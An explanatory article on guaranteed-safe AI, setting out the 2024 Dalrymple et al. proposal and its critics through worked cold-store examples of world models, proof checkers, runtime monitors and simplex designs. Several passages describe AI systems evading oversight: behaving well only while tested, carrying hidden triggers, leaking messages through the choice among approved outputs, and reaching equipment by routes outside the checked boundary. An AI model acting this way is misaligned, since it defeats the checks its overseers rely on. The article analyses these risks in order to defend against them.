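# Guaranteed-safe AI: was it underfunded, or rightly judged infeasible?

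## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what is the dispute about its funding?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful artificial intelligence by mathematical proof. An AI system's output, such as a plan, a piece of software or a machine setting, would take effect only if a proof showed that its effects would stay within limits people had written down beforehand. The name dates from May 2024, when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several existing research programmes under it and called for more attention and resources for all of them. Critics doubted that this check could work outside narrow settings. Since then the two sides have disagreed about whether the field neglected the approach or was right to leave it alone.

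The check has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether a given output meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system runs the hot water in a house and decides every evening how long to fire the boiler. The safety specification could be that no tap ever delivers water above 50 °C. The world model would be a few equations relating firing time, tank size and water use to temperature. Nobody knows how many showers the household will take, so the model allows for any number from none to six. The verifier looks for a proof that a proposed schedule meets the specification in all of those cases. If it finds one, it issues a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, trusted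 program can check. A gatekeeper between the AI system and the boiler lets the schedule through only if the certificate passes. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, here a plain timer that people already trust.

The model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything the real household can do, and possibly more, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in the house. This holds only while the equations describe the house accurately. If someone wraps the tank in a thicker jacket, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the house. For this reason the proposals usually add a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model predicted and raises an alarm when they differ. A model can also be too cautious. If it allows for so many possibilities that only a cold boiler can be proved safe, the guarantee is vacuous, because it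 is true but useless to a household that needs hot water.

The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues adds that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it need not be certain. A proven upper limit on the probability of harm also counts, as do some weaker assurances. The definition doesn't restrict how the AI system itself is built, so the system may be a black box.

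### Proof and testing

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) says that chip designers routinely used automated provers by 2000, but that a fully verified operating-system kernel, seL4, took humans "gargantuan effort".

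Companies that build large AI models instead test them before release and employ red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues object that this can reveal a dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its precautions within a day of release. A malicious developer could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Even a good test record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. A million miles without intervention suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate no longer holds if human drivers learn that they can bully the car.

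This evidence supports the claim that testing gives weaker assurance, but it does not show that stronger assurance is available for the same systems. ChatGPT is an awkward example, because Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that natural language is too open a domain for the method and that it is not a promising route to safe chatbots. The comparison with bridges is also weak. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had better theory, but civil engineers achieved this with load calculations and safety margins, which are far from machine-checked proof. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow a quantitative safety case to combine empirical and theoretical arguments. They make a stronger claim about future systems that could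 substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for which they expect only an approach with an explicit world model to be sufficient.

### From separate agendas to a joint paper

Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design as far back as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961 and do not claim it is new. They count seven more recent agendas as central members of the guaranteed-safe AI family. Christian Szegedy proposed in 2020 to train AI on the whole mathematical literature until it could translate informal mathematics into formal proofs. Jeannette Wing's agenda followed in 2021. Stuart Russell published his in 2022, as did a group around Sanjit Seshia, which set out fifteen principles for verifying systems that contain learned components. Tegmark and Omohundro published theirs in September 2023. Early in 2024 David Dalrymple set out a programme at the Advanced Research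 and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, and Yoshua Bengio described a "cautious scientist" AI that would weigh many possible theories of the world before judging an action safe. Each of the seven has an author who also signed the 2024 paper, so the paper largely brought together people already committed to some version of the idea.

The 2023 proposal differed in emphasis from the one that followed. Tegmark and Omohundro built theirs on proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula introduced in 1998, in which software comes with a proof of its own compliance. They wanted a global standard under which powerful hardware, starting with nuclear weapons, biohazard laboratories and the chips that run AI, would run only such software. They expected most of the deployed programs not to be neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and people would then have them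 rewritten as ordinary code that a prover can handle.

Later that year Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple met at the Bletchley Summit, an international meeting on AI safety in England. They say the summit made them all realize how similar their agendas were and was a key cause of the joint paper. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the writing, and Ammann and Ben Goldhaber coordinated it. The seventeen authors listed their affiliations but not their disciplines, which can be roughly inferred from their other work.

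| Main background | Authors, with affiliation in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Formal methods and logic | Sanjit Seshia (Berkeley), Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Clark Barrett (Stanford), Joseph Halpern (Cornell), Jeannette Wing (Columbia) |
| Machine learning and AI | Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Joar Skalse (Oxford), Christian Szegedy (x.AI), Ding Zhao (Carnegie Mellon), Steve Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research) |
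| Cognitive science and probabilistic programming | Joshua Tenenbaum (MIT), Tan Zhi-Xuan (MIT) |
| Physics, then AI | Max Tegmark (MIT) |
| Research funding and organisation | David Dalrymple (ARIA), Nora Ammann (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), Ben Goldhaber (FAR AI) |

These categories overlap. Szegedy, for example, made his name in deep learning and then turned to formal proof. Only he listed a company that trains frontier models as his affiliation. The author list shows that some eminent machine-learning researchers took the idea seriously, but not how many of their colleagues did, since people sign a position paper because they agree with it.

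### How strong is the claim?

Dalrymple and colleagues call their strategy "promising and underexplored" and argue that the main alternatives are inadequate for safety-critical systems. Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim eight months earlier with the subtitle "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Tegmark and Omohundro's argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently powerful hostile system may find that way.

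The theorem is too weak to support the subtitle. It establishes only that a proof exists, not that anyone can find or store it. For a finite machine, a list of every state it can reach would count as a proof, but for a modern computer that list would be astronomically long. The theorem also assumes that the safety property has already been stated formally, and critics dispute whether anyone can do that. By the end of their paper, the two had softened the claim, writing that the vision "may be the only guaranteed solution".

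The joint paper of 2024 goes further in that direction. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees, such as extracting an understandable program from a trained network and proving things about that program. They want a portfolio that includes both cheap testing and ambitious proof, and they say verified kill switches or tamper-proof sensors would be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail. Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposed that the law should forbid AGI without provable safety bounds, then immediately relaxed this to "quantitative safety bounds at least".

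Ammann makes a still more modest claim. She argues that the approach was worth serious investment before anyone knew whether it would work, but she does not predict success or present it as a solution to all AI risk. She recommends it for domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will combine into something broad. Not all supporters of the approach have moderated their position as she has. Omohundro, replying to the same post, insisted that any approach to AI safety that holds up against powerful systems must use formal methods.

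This spread of positions annoys critics such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper and was offered co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, then present it as necessary for current or near-future AI when discussing its importance. He granted that different people often make the two claims. The complaint matters for funding because a modest programme for verified power-grid controllers and a plan to contain superintelligence would justify very different budgets.

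### What the dispute runs together

"Underfunded" can mean that the approach received little money, that few researchers and laboratories took it up, or that it deserved more support than it got. The first two can differ, since a single large funder can support a field that most researchers ignore. Neither a small budget nor a small number of researchers shows that the approach deserved more, because bad ideas also attract little support. Judging whether it did requires comparing the approach with whatever else the same money and people could have done, based on what funders could have known at the time.

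The early papers contain little that would separate these. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the agenda deserves "substantially more attention and resources" but give no figure for either. Tegmark and Omohundro cite estimates that under $150 million went to AI safety research in 2023 and that about one AI researcher in a thousand worked on safety. Both numbers describe AI safety as a whole, so they would support a complaint that the field was small, but they don't show whether provable methods had an unfair share of it. Any count also depends on which work is included. Ammann defends one specific use of formal methods in AI safety, with a world model and a gatekeeper, so a grant for verified software may or may not belong in the total.

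If uptake was low, sound judgment may be the reason. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that engineers and applied mathematicians have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and he is puzzled that its leading advocates in AI safety mostly dismiss them. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules a prover would need to start from. Hatfield-Dodds, in his comment, called the approach "vaporware" and said it was laughable to claim that useful sound overapproximations are within reach, though he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. He had declined to be an author, so he was probably familiar with the proposal. A commenter who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis, a field close to formal methods, broadly agreed with him.

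The defenders put more weight on unfamiliarity. Most AI safety research is experimental, and the people who do it may never have used a theorem prover. Tegmark and Omohundro suspected that some younger researchers unconsciously equate AI with neural networks and so give up on anything more transparent. Ammann attributes some objections to misreadings of the proposal, such as the idea that it promises complete safety or that it requires formal reasoning about the billions of weights inside a large model. She agrees that nobody can reason formally about the weights, but says the guarantee concerns the formal world model, not the weights. However, one critic's misreading is weak evidence about a whole field, and she describes many of the other reservations as reasonable.

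Uptake may also have stayed low for reasons that have little to do with either. The most obvious possible reason is commercial. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes AI that helps write verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" to build such tools instead of generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues report that guaranteeing even fairly simple properties of software requires highly specialised labour, and that developers have an incentive to skip any costly safety measure. They hope the cost will fall once specifications and verification methods can be reused across models. The approach was also young. When Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration, a defender answered that less than a year had passed since the joint paper, and that no researcher the defender knew of had promised a significant project for 2024.

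Expectations about when AGI will arrive give reasons both for and against working on guaranteed-safe AI. The forecasts that Tegmark and Omohundro quoted in 2023 put AGI at 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, and a researcher who believed the earlier date had good reason to avoid a programme that needed years of groundwork. One commenter on Ammann's post thought most of the plan would work only with AI so capable that the plan no longer mattered. Ammann answers that narrow AI assistants will speed up the writing of models and specifications well before that point, which makes rapid progress in AI a reason to start early.

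## How would such a system produce a guarantee?

A small example, which can be worked by hand, shows the steps. A cold store for medicines must stay at or below 8 °C and is now at 5 °C. An AI system sets the refrigeration plant once an hour and tries to keep the electricity bill down. Each hour the temperature changes by u, the setting the AI system chose, plus w, a disturbance from the weather, deliveries and anything else outside its control. The engineers believe w always lies between −0.5 and +0.5 °C. A setting of −2 is hard cooling, and a positive setting means the plant idles and the store slowly warms.

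That gives a world model of one line:

next temperature = current temperature + u + w, where w can be anything from −0.5 to +0.5

The safety specification is just as short. It requires the temperature to be at or below 8 °C at the end of every hour the schedule covers. If the temperature moves steadily within each hour, checking the end of each hour is enough. Someone still has to choose the 8 °C limit, but that is easier than choosing a limit for vaguer kinds of harm.

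### One proposal through the gatekeeper

Suppose electricity is expensive this afternoon, and the AI system proposes u = +0.8 for the next three hours. Because w could take any value in its range, the world model predicts a range of temperatures. After one hour the store could be anywhere between 5.3 and 6.3 °C, and the range widens with each further hour. Only the warm end matters for the specification. It reaches 6.3 °C after one hour, 7.6 °C after two and 8.9 °C after three. The last figure is over the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the schedule.

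The verifier can return the case that broke the limit, which here is a disturbance of +0.5 for three hours in a row. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for ARIA's research programme, Dalrymple (2024) wanted the checking software to answer an invalid proof with a counterexample or an informative error message, so that an AI system could keep revising until its proof passed. In the cold store, the AI system tries again with u = +0.4.

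| Proposed setting | Worst case after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Gatekeeper's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = +0.8 | 6.3 °C | 7.6 °C | 8.9 °C | Refuse |
| u = +0.4 | 5.9 °C | 6.8 °C | 7.7 °C | Release |

The proof certificate for the second schedule can be as short as three numbers: 5.9, 6.8 and 7.7. The checker starts from 5 and confirms that each number is at least 0.9 (the setting plus the worst disturbance) above the one before and that none exceeds 8. A certificate with 6, 7 and 8 would also pass, because the proof needs only upper limits. Once the certificate passes, the gatekeeper sends the settings to the plant.

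The gatekeeper refused u = +0.8 because it could not rule out the bad case. If the disturbances had cancelled out, the store would have ended at 7.4 °C and the medicines would have been fine. Engineers accept this caution on purpose. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) calls a verifier sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, even if it also rejects some good outputs. Rejected cases go to a fallback, and rejecting good outputs reduces efficiency without weakening the assurance. The guarantee does not depend on the reliability of the AI system that made the proposal. The framework also recommends reporting how often the verifier accepts proposals, which is sensible because a verifier that rejected everything would still be sound.

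### Why checking a proof is cheaper than finding one

Checking a proof takes less time than finding one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 takes less time than finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. Anyone searching for a proof has many possible next steps at every point, most of which lead nowhere, and the number of possible paths multiplies with the length of the proof. A checker only has to confirm that each step of the finished proof follows from the ones before.

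The search was trivial in the cold store because the AI system proposed fixed settings for three hours. Suppose it proposes a permanent rule instead: set u = +0.4 whenever the store is at 7.1 °C or colder, and u = −0.5 whenever it is warmer. Adding up worst cases hour by hour would never finish, because the rule has no last hour. Instead, it is enough to prove that if the store is at or below 8 °C now, it will be at or below 8 °C in an hour. From 7.1 °C or colder, the worst case is 7.1 + 0.4 + 0.5, which is exactly 8. From anywhere between 7.1 and 8 °C, the setting of −0.5 cancels the worst disturbance, so the store gets no warmer. The limit therefore holds in the next hour and, by the same argument, in every hour after that.

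Checking this takes two additions. The hard part was finding the right statement to carry from one hour to the next. In a power grid that a neural network controls, people may be unable to write that statement by hand. *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of ARIA's plan (Ammann, May 2026), proposes having AI learn such statements. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It can only fall as the system runs, so a system that starts below a given level stays below it. Training a neural network to produce such a function can be feasible when writing one by hand is hopeless, and checking the result takes far less work than finding it.

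This asymmetry allows an untrusted AI system to write the proofs. A false proof would not help the system deceive the gatekeeper, because the checker would reject it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, and that people need to understand only those lines. Even though proofs are easy to check, it is still unknown whether AI can find them for systems of practical size at a reasonable cost.

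### Yes/no proofs, probability bounds and bounds in the limit

The certificate for u = +0.4 is a yes/no proof that the store stays within the limit for every disturbance in the range. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a proof that two subsystems will never operate at the same time.

A proved bound on a probability is a weaker guarantee but often a more defensible one, because no engineer can promise that the disturbance will always stay between −0.5 and +0.5. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of at most 0.1 per cent that it leaves that range in any given hour (whether anyone can trust such a figure is a question about the world model). Then the probability that it does so within three hours is at most 0.3 per cent, and the store stays within its limit with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule: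 if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The real risk to the medicines is lower, because a disturbance slightly outside the range would usually do no harm.

The same formula gives only a weak guarantee over long periods. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.999 to the power of 8,760 is about 0.0002. If the range really failed in 0.1 per cent of hours, it would fail about nine times a year.

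The last type of guarantee holds only as computation grows without limit. Suppose the engineers considering the refused setting of u = +0.8 also know that every value in the disturbance's range is equally likely and that each hour is independent of the others. An exact calculation then gives a 12.15 per cent chance that the store is above 8 °C after three hours. Most real models are too complicated for an exact calculation, so a computer has to sample, simulating the three hours repeatedly and recording how often the store overheats. That share approaches 12.15 per cent as the number of runs grows, but no single estimate is certain. With ten runs, for example, there is about a 27 per cent chance that the store never overheats.

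In a case this simple, standard statistics shows that about 26,500 runs are enough to put the estimate within one percentage point of the true figure with 99 per cent confidence. For a complicated model, a sampler can miss a whole class of events for a long time, and there may be no known number of runs that is enough. That is why *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats a proof that the estimates converge as weaker than a proved bound, although converging estimates become more trustworthy as the computation continues.

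Dalrymple's plan allowed a log of the sampling run to serve as a certificate. A checker can confirm that the log is valid and that its random numbers match a public source. This shows that the run was carried out honestly, but not that its estimate is close to the truth.

The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues covers all of these guarantees. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. For a store at 5 °C and a setting of +0.4, the set contains every distribution over temperatures between 4.9 and 5.9 °C. The verifier must prove safety for all of them, which is stricter than proving it for an average. Dalrymple and colleagues call the use of a set nondeterminism and suggest it for modelling people, since a model can list what someone might do without assigning a probability to each action. The specification assigns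 a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number falls within a permissible set. For the cold store, that might be any probability of at least 99.7 per cent that the temperature stays within the limit.

### The graded levels

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade different ways of building each component by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, not by how feasible it is.

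| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
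| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomised content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A logical formula in which neural networks interpret some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
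| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

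Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The cold store reaches level 10, since anyone can read its proof, and its specification is at level 3. Its world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5, but nobody has derived this model's range of ±0.5 from the laws of physics, so by the wording of the levels it belongs at level 3 if it has been audited.

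Level 5, the top of the scale, has no world model because its specification must hold in every possible world. Such a specification can only concern the AI system's own output. For example, "the setting never exceeds +0.5" is true however the weather behaves, but whether "the store never exceeds 8 °C" is true depends on the store. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model because most of what people care about is outcomes.

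A high level in one of the three components doesn't make up for a low level in another, so a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as good as the simulator. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA aimed at levels 2 to 4 for the world model and 7 to 9 for the verifier. A level 7 verifier has no known bound on its error after a finite time, so the plan accepted guarantees slightly weaker than those the joint paper calls strong. After public feedback and talks with experts, Dalrymple had broadened the plan to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided the method also searches deliberately for the worst case.

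### When someone leaves the door open

In the first hour of the schedule with u = +0.4, someone leaves the door open. The disturbance is +2, four times the largest value in the model, and the store reaches 7.4 °C. The runtime monitor compares this with the predicted maximum for that hour, 5.9 °C, and raises the alarm, although 7.4 °C is still within the limit.

It has to react before the store reaches the limit, because the proof no longer applies. Even if someone shuts the door immediately, another hour at +0.4 could take the store to 8.3 °C. The backup controller therefore takes over and cools at u = −2. If the door is shut, the store will be between 4.9 and 5.9 °C an hour later. If it is still open, the cooling and the warm air cancel out, and the store stays at 7.4 °C.

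A trusted backup is necessary because disabling an AI system without one can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not have its controller disabled while it is moving. The backup has to bring the car to a safe state first. In Dalrymple's plan, the backup gives up some performance in exchange for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

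The medicines were saved partly because of timing. If the door had opened in the third hour, with the store already at its worst case of 6.8 °C, the temperature would have reached 9.2 °C before the monitor had a reading to compare. A monitor detects a faulty model only after events have departed from its predictions. More frequent readings shorten the delay. If the temperature changes evenly through the hour, a monitor that checked every ten minutes would have raised the alarm at about 5.4 °C instead of 7.4 °C.

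The engineers could also include open doors in the model by letting w go as high as +2, so that the proof would cover the accident. But starting from 5 °C, the gatekeeper would then release no three-hour schedule warmer than u = −1, and the store would use more electricity every day in case someone left the door open. Runtime monitoring lets engineers keep a narrower model for ordinary days, but the assurance is weaker on other days.

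### Short horizons and the black-box simplex design

Another way to limit the damage from a wrong model is to guarantee safety for only a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest releasing an AI system for a finite period, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period leaves less time for the model to go wrong and makes the proof easier. Starting from 5 °C, for example, the cold store's setting of +0.4 is provably safe for three hours but not for four, when the temperature could reach 8.6 °C. But a shorter period also leaves less time to produce the next proof.

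In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson expected guarantees to cover short periods at best. Control engineering suggests one possible use for a guarantee that lasts only three hours. In the Simplex design, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine. When a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach a safety limit, it switches control to a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

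Building a backup controller that is provably safe in every situation can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which neither the main controller nor the backup has to be verified in advance. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process.) A decision module stores one plan that it has already shown to be permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits if it follows the plan and then repeats the last command forever. At each step the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a plan that starts with that command. If the decision module can show that the new plan is permanently safe, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. Otherwise it carries out the next command of the old plan.

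The gatekeeper rejected u = +0.8 for the cold store as a three-hour commitment, but it accepts the same setting as the first step of a plan that continues with u = −2, because the store reaches 6.3 °C at worst and then cools. When the AI system proposes +0.8 again in the second hour, the plan passes again, since the worst case is 7.6 °C followed by cooling. If the store has reached 7.6 °C after two hours, a third hour at +0.8 could take it to 8.9 °C, so the decision module rejects the proposal and follows its stored plan, which is to cool. In milder weather the store would be at 6.6 °C after two hours, and the third hour at +0.8 would be allowed. The limit holds in either case, and the AI system can use a setting that the fixed schedule ruled out.

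The proof therefore only has to show that the backup can still recover after the AI system's command. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this to answer the worry about short horizons, arguing that the main controller needs verification only a couple of steps ahead, yet the assurance continues for as long as the system runs. The long-horizon problem remains in the backup plan, however, which must be safe forever. That is manageable when the plan ends in a simple state. Mehmood and colleagues mention a car that stops at the roadside, a drone that lands, and a group of aircraft that fly in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene.

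Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The first, on safety, is that the system stays within its limits whatever the two controllers propose, provided it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction, since the system starts with a safe plan and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. They point out that this theorem is easy to satisfy on its own, because a module that rejected every new plan would satisfy it. The second theorem, on transparency, therefore gives conditions under which the main controller keeps full control. Its commands must always be recoverable, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one starting with the proposed command exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

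Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle without colliding. When neural networks trained to avoid collisions controlled the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, fifteen aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart. If the module runs out of time to check a new plan, it keeps following the stored one, so a slow check can reduce performance but not safety.

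This is good evidence that the design works when the physics is well known and a safe resting state exists. It is much weaker evidence for an AI system whose outputs are hard to undo, since no action comparable to turning the cooling up would make a dangerous molecule safe once it was released. The theorems also assume an accurate model, which Mehmood and colleagues do not find overly burdensome because traditional control theory needs one too. But the simplex design lets the AI system run closer to the limit, reducing the margin that saved the medicines when the door opened. A store at 6.6 °C with a setting of +0.8 would reach 9.4 °C if someone left the door open for that hour.

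### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the upper temperature limit. The specification has no lower limit, so after the alarm the backup controller could keep cooling at −2 and take the store from 7.4 °C to just below freezing within three hours. If the medicines cannot survive freezing, the system would ruin them without violating its specification. An engineer would quickly notice this omission in a cold store, but missing requirements are harder to notice in a long specification.

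The proof also relies on a measured starting temperature. If the thermometer reads 5 °C when the store is really at 7 °C, the schedule with u = +0.4 could let the store reach 8.8 °C in the second hour. The runtime monitor would probably not raise an alarm, because it uses the same thermometer.

A guarantee also depends on assumptions outside the proof. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a framework for restricting what an AI system can do to the outside world. Its machine-checked proofs show that a software boundary enforces its policy whatever the AI model does, so nobody has to trust the model, its training or its prompts. People still have to trust that the policy is right, that the abstract description matches the real software, that the verification tools work, and that every external effect passes through the boundary. In the cold store, that last assumption would fail if the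 AI system could also reach the plant through its maintenance software.

An approved output can also carry a hidden message. Many settings would pass the gatekeeper, and an AI system could encode information in its choice among them, for example by proposing +0.4137 instead of +0.4. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The engineers could ask for the warmest three-hour setting, to one decimal place, that is provably safe. Only +0.5 qualifies, so the AI system can either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, a cap on the number of possible answers would reduce the leak but not eliminate it. With 26 permitted settings, each schedule could still leak a little under five bits.

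The method treats the AI system as something to contain and does not try to change its goals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the method to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, though they may be capable enough to help someone cause large-scale harm. An AI system that used physics missing from the world model could cause harm by a route the model did not include, and its certificate would still pass.

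## Can a world model be accurate enough for open-ended settings?

Every certificate in the cold store depended on the unproven claim that weather, deliveries and other disturbances change the temperature by at most half a degree an hour. An engineer could defend that figure with a year of thermometer readings. The critics doubt that anyone could defend a comparable claim about a virus, an economy or a crowd.

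### Dickson's case against the models

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so they can show that one statement follows from others but not that those others describe the world. His main example is the computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, and a short circuit could still have stopped the program. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the total risk to software and programming errors. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

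Dickson regards self-driving cars as the best test of current practice, because they rely on machine learning, lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily in them. Formal verification helps engineers check the models on board, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He concludes that guarantees about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of what the systems do, over short periods. He also argues that proofs about physical machines would be so valuable that, if they were remotely practical, several would already exist.

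If the obstacle has been the cost of skilled labour, which better software could reduce, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the models are impossible.

He next objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, he argues, a computer would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of activity in a single cell of about two billion atoms, and they picked an unusually simple cell to make the task manageable. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would cover roughly 10¹⁸ times as many cell-minutes, and human cells are more complex than the one they simulated.

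A simulation also needs a starting state, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure it. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson complains that the joint paper of 2024 confines this problem to a footnote and offers no solution. In that footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from data and allowing conservatively for uncertainty, but they do not develop the idea there.

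Dickson's figures rule out an exact prediction of what a virus would do in a particular body, but they rule out a guarantee only if it requires such a prediction.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving an AI system safe within a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about whether each failure would happen.

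Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the cold store, for example, anyone can compare the ±0.5 range with the readings. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit, usually with less work. The formal version adds a verifier, which covers every combination of events that the assumptions allow, such as three bad hours in a row. This is a real gain when the assumptions are simple and their combined consequences are hard to see, but a small one when the assumptions themselves are doubtful, which is the case that worries Hatfield-Dodds.

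In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but these proposals offer one that holds if the model is right, a condition readers could easily miss if they see only the word "guaranteed". The monitor checks whether the model is still right.

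Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is predictable enough for people to build a good world model. This inference is weaker than it looks. A planner needs to predict only the course of events it is steering towards, and it can correct its errors on the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The planner's knowledge may also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can audit.

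### What soundness costs

Nora Ammann replies to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but not exact. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The model is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49 degrees, and it is enough to prove that a pan of water will not boil.

The same idea works for starting conditions. If the thermometer in the cold store can be wrong by up to 0.3 °C, the engineers can start the proof from 5.3 °C instead of 5 °C, without knowing the exact temperature. The warmest setting that passes for three hours then falls from +0.5 to +0.4.

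A model can also leave out detail. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, so the researchers replaced it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that a simple model can be useful, but it provides little evidence about whether a simple model can be sound.

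The cold store shows how much soundness limits the choice of setting. Starting from 5 °C, a constant setting u passes for three hours if 5 + 3(u + d) is at most 8, where d is the largest disturbance in the model. The warmest setting that passes is therefore 1 − d, which gives the +0.5 found earlier for ordinary days and the −1 for a model that covers an open door.

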